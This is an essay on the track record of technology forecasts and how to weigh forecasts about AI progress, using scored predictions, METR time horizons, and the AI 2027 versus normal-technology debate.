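Of the 20 inventions that experts predicted would change the world, eight did. That 40% success rate is four times what random picks would achieve, because only 10% of all the inventions changed the world. Experts predicted 80% of the inventions that did and 13% of those that didn't, so a world-changing invention was six times as likely to have been predicted as any other (a likelihood ratio of 6). If 40% of all the inventions had changed the world, the same success rate would have been no better than picking at random. Someone who looks only at the 12 failed predictions may conclude that experts know nothing, and someone who looks only at the eight successes and the two dismissals that proved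 wrong may conclude that enthusiasts are usually right.

Real studies mostly cover the top row of this table, because people write down what they expect to happen more often than what they don't. It can also be hard to tell whether a prediction came true. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

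### Three scored records

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. It named 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted it as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% passed. A rating of 3 meant "not yet", so a forecast that was merely too early usually counted as a failure. The best ratings went to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of the worst went to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

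About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but fewer than half were right in every other field. The economist John Kay noticed the same pattern. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) wrote that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. This record is more encouraging for forecasts of what AI itself will be able to do than for the cures, clean energy and new materials that Amodei and Hassabis hope AI will bring, since those belong to fields where forecasters did badly.

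Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts on their list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives a good reason to doubt that they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance. Kahn and Wiener's book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they call even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so anything on the main list should have had a better chance than 83%. Their hit rate of 45% is respectable for such specific predictions, but it is far below the roughly 90% they expected.

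In a more recent study, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than their foresight, so nobody could accuse him of picking people who turned out to be right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, for predictions about technology. The table gives the share of clear-cut predictions made at least 30 years ahead that came true. The figures come from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, and the third column covers the first column's predictions minus the second's.

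| | All predictions | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 19% |

All three were better at predicting technology than its effects. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, but he also thought that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. The samples are small, and only 15 of Asimov's predictions about technology alone were clearly right or wrong. The table also leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting them all as failures lowers the overall figures to 35%, 40% and 28%, but the gap between technology and its effects remains.

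*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), an older study of American predictions, found the same gap. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about technology itself, and fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. The study also has some of the rare evidence on predictions that things would stay the same. These were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, so expecting little change is not enough reason to trust a sceptic more.

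### A harsher marker

Karnofsky concluded that the science fiction writers had done about as well as a thoughtful person might at anything, and that their record was no reason to give up on long-range forecasts. The programmer Dan Luu was much more pessimistic. He took the futurists from a Wikipedia list, to avoid choosing them himself, and graded their predictions strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects humans to merge with machines in the 2040s, scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10%.

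Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu explains how a futurist can get a reputation for accuracy. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to talk about, and very few people will check the other 480.

Luu also thinks Karnofsky was too generous. He objects that Arb marked some vague statements as correct, including a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and that Karnofsky left near misses out of the percentages instead of counting them as misses. These criticisms are fair, and they matter most for the vaguest predictions. Kurzweil's record shows how much the marking matters. In a review Karnofsky cites, about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were false. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

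Grading predictions strictly can also be unfair to a forecaster whose general picture is right. Someone who predicted in 1990 that most people would carry a pocket computer by 2005 would have been wrong, but readers who believed the prediction would have been better prepared than those who dismissed it. Luu accepts that bold predictions can be useful even when their dates are wrong, but he doesn't think this excuses Kurzweil, because the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants.

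Luu found better records among people who knew a subject thoroughly. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of his nine predictions about computing right, and Microsoft's leaders foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. These examples give some reason to trust the people who build AI, but Luu admits he chose them from memory, and Wise found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy. Ballmer had the same kind of inside knowledge as his predecessors at Microsoft and still misjudged the iPhone.

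Gloomy futurists have done no better than cheerful ones. The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

### Coal, atoms and early AI

Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and he extended the pattern to technology and then to thought itself. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but the world economy grew by about 3% that year. Although AI was improving very fast in 2025, a correct date deserves little credit when it is based on the doubling of coal production, which has no bearing on when AI would improve.

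The promises about atomic power had much better science behind them. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. Clarke imagined in 1960 that factories with cheap thermonuclear power might be extracting metals from the sea before the end of the century. Fission reactors work and now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, but they never made it nearly free. Fusion is still not a commercial source of power. Strauss was right that the technology would work but underestimated its cost, and forecasters of AI could easily make the same mistake.

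The AI researchers of 1956 to 1973 were wrong about how soon machines would become capable. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read these predictions in context and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. An even more famous prediction comes from a 1970 *Life* article that quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with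 average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that Shakey, a robot that could barely get along a straight corridor, could explore the moon on its own for months.

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. The largest group was right and the other two were wrong, at least if a machine has to match people at everything.

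This episode should count against today's forecasts as one large failure by a small group of people, not as dozens of separate ones. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a well-known collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Simon and Minsky also had far less evidence than a forecaster has in 2026. They were extrapolating from programs that played games and solved simple problems, whereas programs now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century.

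The failure made later researchers cautious, and their caution eventually caused mistakes too. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective charity, found that most people there wanted to talk about AI, and wrote an article worrying that they were wasting their time. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews says it is now extremely obvious that he was wrong. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, but most of them hadn't seen it coming.

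Matthews now works for a funder in the field, and he is remembering people who went on to become influential, so his story is one more famous case and doesn't measure how often such people are right. He himself notes that an earlier group of technological enthusiasts, the Extropians, has a bad record. But his account helps show that the silence of respectable institutions in 2015 was weak evidence that AI wouldn't matter, because they would have been silent either way.

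### Recent forecasts about AI

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to score than earlier ones because they give numbers and dates. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
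| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

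These are impressive results for a year of rapid change. The forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five tests, a little too optimistic about one and too cautious about two. They did worse on events outside the laboratory. Revenue reached almost twice the level they expected, and the public took much less notice than they had predicted. The revenue figure they started from was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19 billion.

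They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for models helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but did not expect that they could usefully help novices.

The people who took part were mostly young AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates predicted the test scores about as well or slightly better, so the participants' success with the tests doesn't support the earlier date. A forecaster can be right about next year's test scores and wrong about what those scores will lead to, and one year of results isn't enough to show which group is right about 2030.

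Forecasters in spring 2026 were probably too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to predict the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person takes. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

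AI investment has also outpaced a forecast that many people thought was wild. Matthews notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that companies would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. They were on course to spend $650 billion to $700 billion.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI milestones with the dates that forecasters gave for them. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years before the forecast. Progress with physical objects has been slower. Forecasters expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but no machine could do so when the essay appeared.

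Forecasts of technology don't err in one consistent direction that readers could correct for. Long-range forecasts have mostly predicted advances too early, except in electronics and computing. Recent forecasts of AI's test results a year or less ahead have been about right or too late. Predictions of what people will do with a technology are less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, and for AI they have been wrong in both directions. A prediction that AI will be able to do a certain kind of desk work within two years deserves to be taken fairly seriously. The past record justifies much wider uncertainty about whether this ability will end poverty or leave offices empty by 2035.

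### Warnings from people with something to sell

Long-range forecasts about AI can't be scored yet, so people often judge the forecasters instead. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Collective[i], argues that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because the danger makes them important. Andreessen thinks some heads of AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups. Others suspect that a company that says its product could destroy the world is really advertising its power.

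Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the academic version of the charge. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also accuse prominent figures in Silicon Valley of using alarm to win attention, political power and investment. Their search for papers ended in September 2024, so it missed most of the striking evidence about what AI can do. Weak support for claims of existential risk also doesn't show that those claims are false.

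A speaker's motive matters only if it changes how likely they are to make a statement when it is false. Suppose the head of an AI company would warn of catastrophe with a probability of 75% if the danger were serious and 50% if it weren't, because a warning is good publicity either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who gave the danger a 20% chance should raise that to 27%. If the head of the company would issue the same warning whatever the facts, the ratio is 1 and the listener should ignore the warning. A warning would be evidence that AI is safe only if companies were *more* likely to warn when there was no danger, which is hard to believe. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) make this point in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, writing that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

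The marketing explanation also fits the dates poorly. Messer says talk of superintelligence and extinction took over in late 2023, once predictions of mass unemployment had stopped impressing people. But Good wrote about an "explosion" of machine intelligence in 1959, and AI risk dominated the conference that Matthews attended in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Some of the people he met there later helped found or build Anthropic. Before they had anything to sell, they already believed that AI would be enormously important, though their present interests may make it harder for them to change their minds.

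Companies hide the dangers of their products more often than they advertise them. Tobacco companies, for example, hid theirs for decades. This makes warnings from AI developers a little more informative than a cynic would allow. A warning is even more informative when it goes against the speaker's own interests. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down could hurt Anthropic considerably if it acted alone, but much less if its rivals had to slow down too. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the call within days. Amodei's call and their endorsements don't amount to four separate warnings, because the endorsements were all reactions to the same essay and each man could agree without promising to act alone.

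### Resignations and denials

Employees who resign usually give up more than employers who write essays. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He also cited a chance of more than 10% that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

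It is hard to explain these resignations as marketing for the companies, and they are good evidence that the two men meant what they said. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 people, and that even if there were no serious danger, each would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. Newspapers report the one who leaves and not the thousands who stay, so the bare fact that somebody has resigned has a likelihood ratio of about 1. (Those who stay have salaries and shares to protect, so their silence doesn't show much either.)

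The two men's claims should count for more when they concern things they could see for themselves. Robinson was in an excellent position to know how OpenAI handled safety, and his complaint becomes hard to dismiss if people in similar jobs keep making it. His experience is much weaker evidence about whether AI will transform the world. Coxon knew how fast the models were improving, but nobody can tell from working in a laboratory whether the chance of extinction is 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

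The same rule applies to people who deny the danger. Nvidia earns more if companies keep buying chips, so Jensen Huang would probably call warnings of doom irresponsible whether or not they were true. Andreessen invests in technology companies, so light regulation benefits him, just as strict regulation might benefit Anthropic. Suppose a chip seller has an 80% chance of denying the danger if it is serious and a 95% chance if it isn't. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84. Together, the denial and the developer's warning raise the listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 20% to 24%. These figures are invented, but they would have to be very different for the public quarrel over motives to provide much evidence.

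Arguments and data can be sound even when the person presenting them has an interest in the matter. Messer points out that the American unemployment rate stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026. He also cites a March 2026 paper in which Anthropic's own economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. That finding deserves extra trust because it doesn't help Anthropic, whose head warns about lost jobs. It is good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but it has little bearing on unemployment in 2035 and almost none on cyberattacks or loss of control.

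### The resemblance to religion

Critics also compare the AI story to religious prophecy, with its approaching end of the world, its promise of abundance or eternal life, and its small group of people who know what is coming. They can point to Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini report that he calls the merging of human and machine intelligence our "destiny", and that he answered "Not yet" when an interviewer asked him whether God exists.

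If a technology really were about to bring either great abundance or disaster, an accurate description of it would sound like prophecy. Szilard and Einstein's letter could have sounded that way to a reader in 1939. False predictions on the same scale sound much the same, so the resemblance to prophecy barely helps to tell true predictions from false ones.

Religious predictions of the end of the world have all failed, as critics may point out, but we would see that record in any case, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The record is more informative about disasters that leave survivors, such as the famines Ehrlich expected, and people who predicted such disasters have often been wrong.

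Some habits that people associate with prophecy are better evidence against a forecaster, such as being certain about the distant future or moving a predicted date without admitting that anything went wrong. Luu notes that Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. A forecaster who learns something new should change the date, but if it moves by more than a year for every year that passes, the method is probably bad.

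These habits vary a lot among people who expect AI to transform the world. The charge is strongest against Kurzweil's claim that the outcome is inevitable. It is much weaker against Carlsmith, who published a probability for each step of his argument and invited readers to change the numbers, or against the LEAP panel, whose forecasts can be proved wrong by specific dates.

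## How the speed of AI progress should change the estimate

A forecast with a date is partly a forecast about speed, and people often treat several speeds as one. AI's capability improves at one rate, its use spreads at another, and laws, schools, firms and habits then adapt to it at a third.

Technical progress, adoption and regulation can move at very different speeds, as they did with cars. A steam car went faster than 120 miles an hour in 1906, when hardly anyone owned a car. Most American families had one by the end of the 1920s, and Britain began to require a driving test in 1935, but nobody could have predicted those dates from the speed record.

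A stall in AI capability should change our estimate of diffusion more than rapid progress should. People can't make much use of a machine that doesn't work, so if AI stopped improving tomorrow, that would be strong evidence against many of the changes forecasters expect. But a machine that works very well may go unused for years because it is expensive or illegal, or because nobody has reorganized their work to use it. Diffusion can also be much faster than adaptation. For example, large numbers of pupils were using chatbots before most schools had decided what to do about homework.

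### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR has over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can. An AI agent then tries each task six times. It fails more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

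METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against common misreadings of its time horizons. A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that AI can do whatever an employee does in 16 hours. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project might have needed far less time.

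Success half the time is also a low standard, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he asks for figures at 95% or 99%. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure those, but the shape of the curve gives a rough idea. It has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% and just over 3 hours at 80%. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.85, and the formula then supplies the last two rows. The right-hand column assumes that every horizon doubles each 3.6 months.

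| Success rate required | Longest task | Delay before this reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 3 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | 30 minutes | 18 months |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 28 months |

Marcus is right that the headline figure makes AI sound far more dependable than it is. However, METR has found very similar growth at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, AI will become reliable at a task about two years after it can first do it unreliably. That delay matters to a company planning next year's staffing, but much less to a forecast for 2040.

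The 3.6-month doubling time comes from METR's latest update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at about 196 days over its whole record and 131 days since 2023. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028. At 196 days per doubling, it would take until the spring of 2030.

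Measurements of individual models are noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for one model, which covers more than a year of progress at the current rate. The trend is more reliable than any single measurement because it is based on many models over several years.

A more basic criticism is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every answer, the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own circle. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a system that couldn't do tidy programming tasks couldn't do untidy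 ones either. But METR's newer tests, which involve judgment, support his criticism of the tasks. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The Epoch index and real work

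The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. Its newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best.

Five points on the index is about four months of normal progress. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI measured 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling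 every 3.7 months. The two measures agree well, but they partly test the same models on the same skills, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The index poorly predicts how well a model will do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, and on every task all six fell short of the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on this work, although the two roughly tie on the index.

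AI companies have begun to publish similar figures about themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the famous graphs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These tasks are 33 and 41 times shorter than the Epoch index and METR's tests suggest. He also finds that the task length for OpenAI's agents at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the graphs imply.

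The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A 40-fold gap is a little over five doublings, or about 19 months of progress at METR's rate. If real work is improving more slowly than test results, the gap will keep widening. OpenAI's own figures are less clear on this than Naam suggests. By October, its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the four percentages in the table suggests that the length of task they could handle at a given success rate grew roughly three to five times in seven months, compared with about four times at METR's rate. Real work seems to have kept up with the tests at around 50% success, but not at 80%.

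One explanation may be that agents are still bad at some kinds of work, regardless of length. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Improvement on easy kinds of work can raise the average quickly and still leave an 80% success rate out of reach. The figures also depend on which tasks OpenAI's researchers give the agents, and people may give harder tasks to better agents.

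### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI belongs with electricity and the internet and is not like a new species. They expect even very capable AI to take decades to have its full economic and social effects.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt those products, and their use gradually spreads through the economy. The large effects come only at the end, and each stage has its own limit on speed. A better model speeds up the first stage, but by itself does little to speed up adoption at a hospital that has to retrain its staff.

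The main historical example is factory electrification. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they usually kept the old shafts and belts and gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the flow of production, gave each machine its own motor, and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. This took about forty years, even though the motors had worked from the start.

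Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes can kill people. They describe a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Experiences like that make hospitals and regulators cautious. This caution also slows invention, because developers can learn some things only by using a system in the real world, and they can't let it make thousands of fatal mistakes to learn faster.

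Narayanan and Kapoor present their picture of the future as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and don't try to predict what happens once AI is far more advanced. They call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and think that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, starting with those about slow diffusion and speed limits. The comparison with factories is weak in one respect, because a motor can't rearrange a building or teach a foreman how to use it, while a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of fitting itself in, as a new employee does. Electrification is therefore a better guide to tools than to something that can learn a job. How good a guide it is to AI depends on how capable AI becomes, so the slow spread of electricity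 can't settle that question.

### The case that AI will speed up its own development

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published in April 2025. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes good enough at programming to do an AI company's coding.
2. It then learns to do the rest of AI research, including choosing which experiments are worth running.
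3. AI researchers produce better AI, which does the research faster still.
4. All this can happen inside a few companies, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't hold it back.

If the argument is right, the history of electrification isn't relevant until very late. AI could become far more capable than people while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy the previous version.

A simple formula helps explain why the last stretch of automation matters so much. If AI does a share s of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

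overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s).

Automating half of research work doubles its speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Progress can therefore look unremarkable for a long time and then accelerate sharply as AI takes over the last human steps. But if 20% of the work can't be sped up by more intelligence, such as waiting for experiments to run or for users to report problems, research can never become more than five times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor think such outside limits will constrain progress, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to get around most of them.

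METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal information. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project got this evidence in November 2026, and it surprised even the project's most confident member.

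Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. On the simple formula, that corresponds to automating 41% of the work. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

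They reached this date by several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But the methods are not independent, since most extend recent trends in the same few measures, and METR's assessment influenced the final forecasts more than any other source. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam also mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

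OpenAI researchers said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people, which suggests that choosing what to try, the second step in the argument, remains largely human work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. His figure seems more reasonable than the AI Futures Project's, because the project's new date depends heavily on one partly hidden source.

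### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, before most of this evidence existed, the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

Both sides accepted that AI would be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that it would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do, faster, more cheaply and at least as well as the best of them. Even Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that their view had failed if people built and used strong AGI within ten years. Both sides thought AI might master most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 yet still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI behave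 as people intend, that AI must not control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid increase in capability would be dangerous.

The statement's forecast about benchmarks has held up well. It said AI might master ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test then still in preparation. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

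Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year of that forecast, in October 2026, an Anthropic model found a fast method for 3-SAT without human input. If theoretical computer science counts as science, both sides underestimated how fast AI would progress.

*AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred, but not much faster. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and in July they revised this to about 75%. Scores on a test of fixing software faults rose more slowly than they had expected, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. They were grading their own predictions, and a different way of averaging them would have given 84%. At 75% of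 the predicted pace, the scenario's final events would move from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028. A one-year error is serious when setting next year's AI policy, but it is small compared with the gap between this scenario and a forecast of 2070 or never.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen have changed their dates a lot. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By the time of the joint statement, they were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than Kurzweil's steady postponements, because they suggest that the forecasters are responding to evidence.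 But a forecast that shifts by several years within a single year needs a wide margin of error.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to test because it covers decades. The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for fits their view well, and so does steady economic growth. But *AI 2027* also predicts that the economy will change later than the laboratories, so ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence for either side. A better test is whether AI research keeps accelerating as companies automate more of it. If Anthropic automated 80% of its research and progress didn't get much faster, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If strong AGI arrived by 2030, they would have to concede that they were wrong.

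In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews. That may be true, but a reader who adopts neither can consistently give each a probability and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lets readers separate beliefs about AI's capabilities from beliefs about their effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The researchers gave respondents descriptions of how AI might look in 2030 and asked how likely each was to be the closest match to reality.

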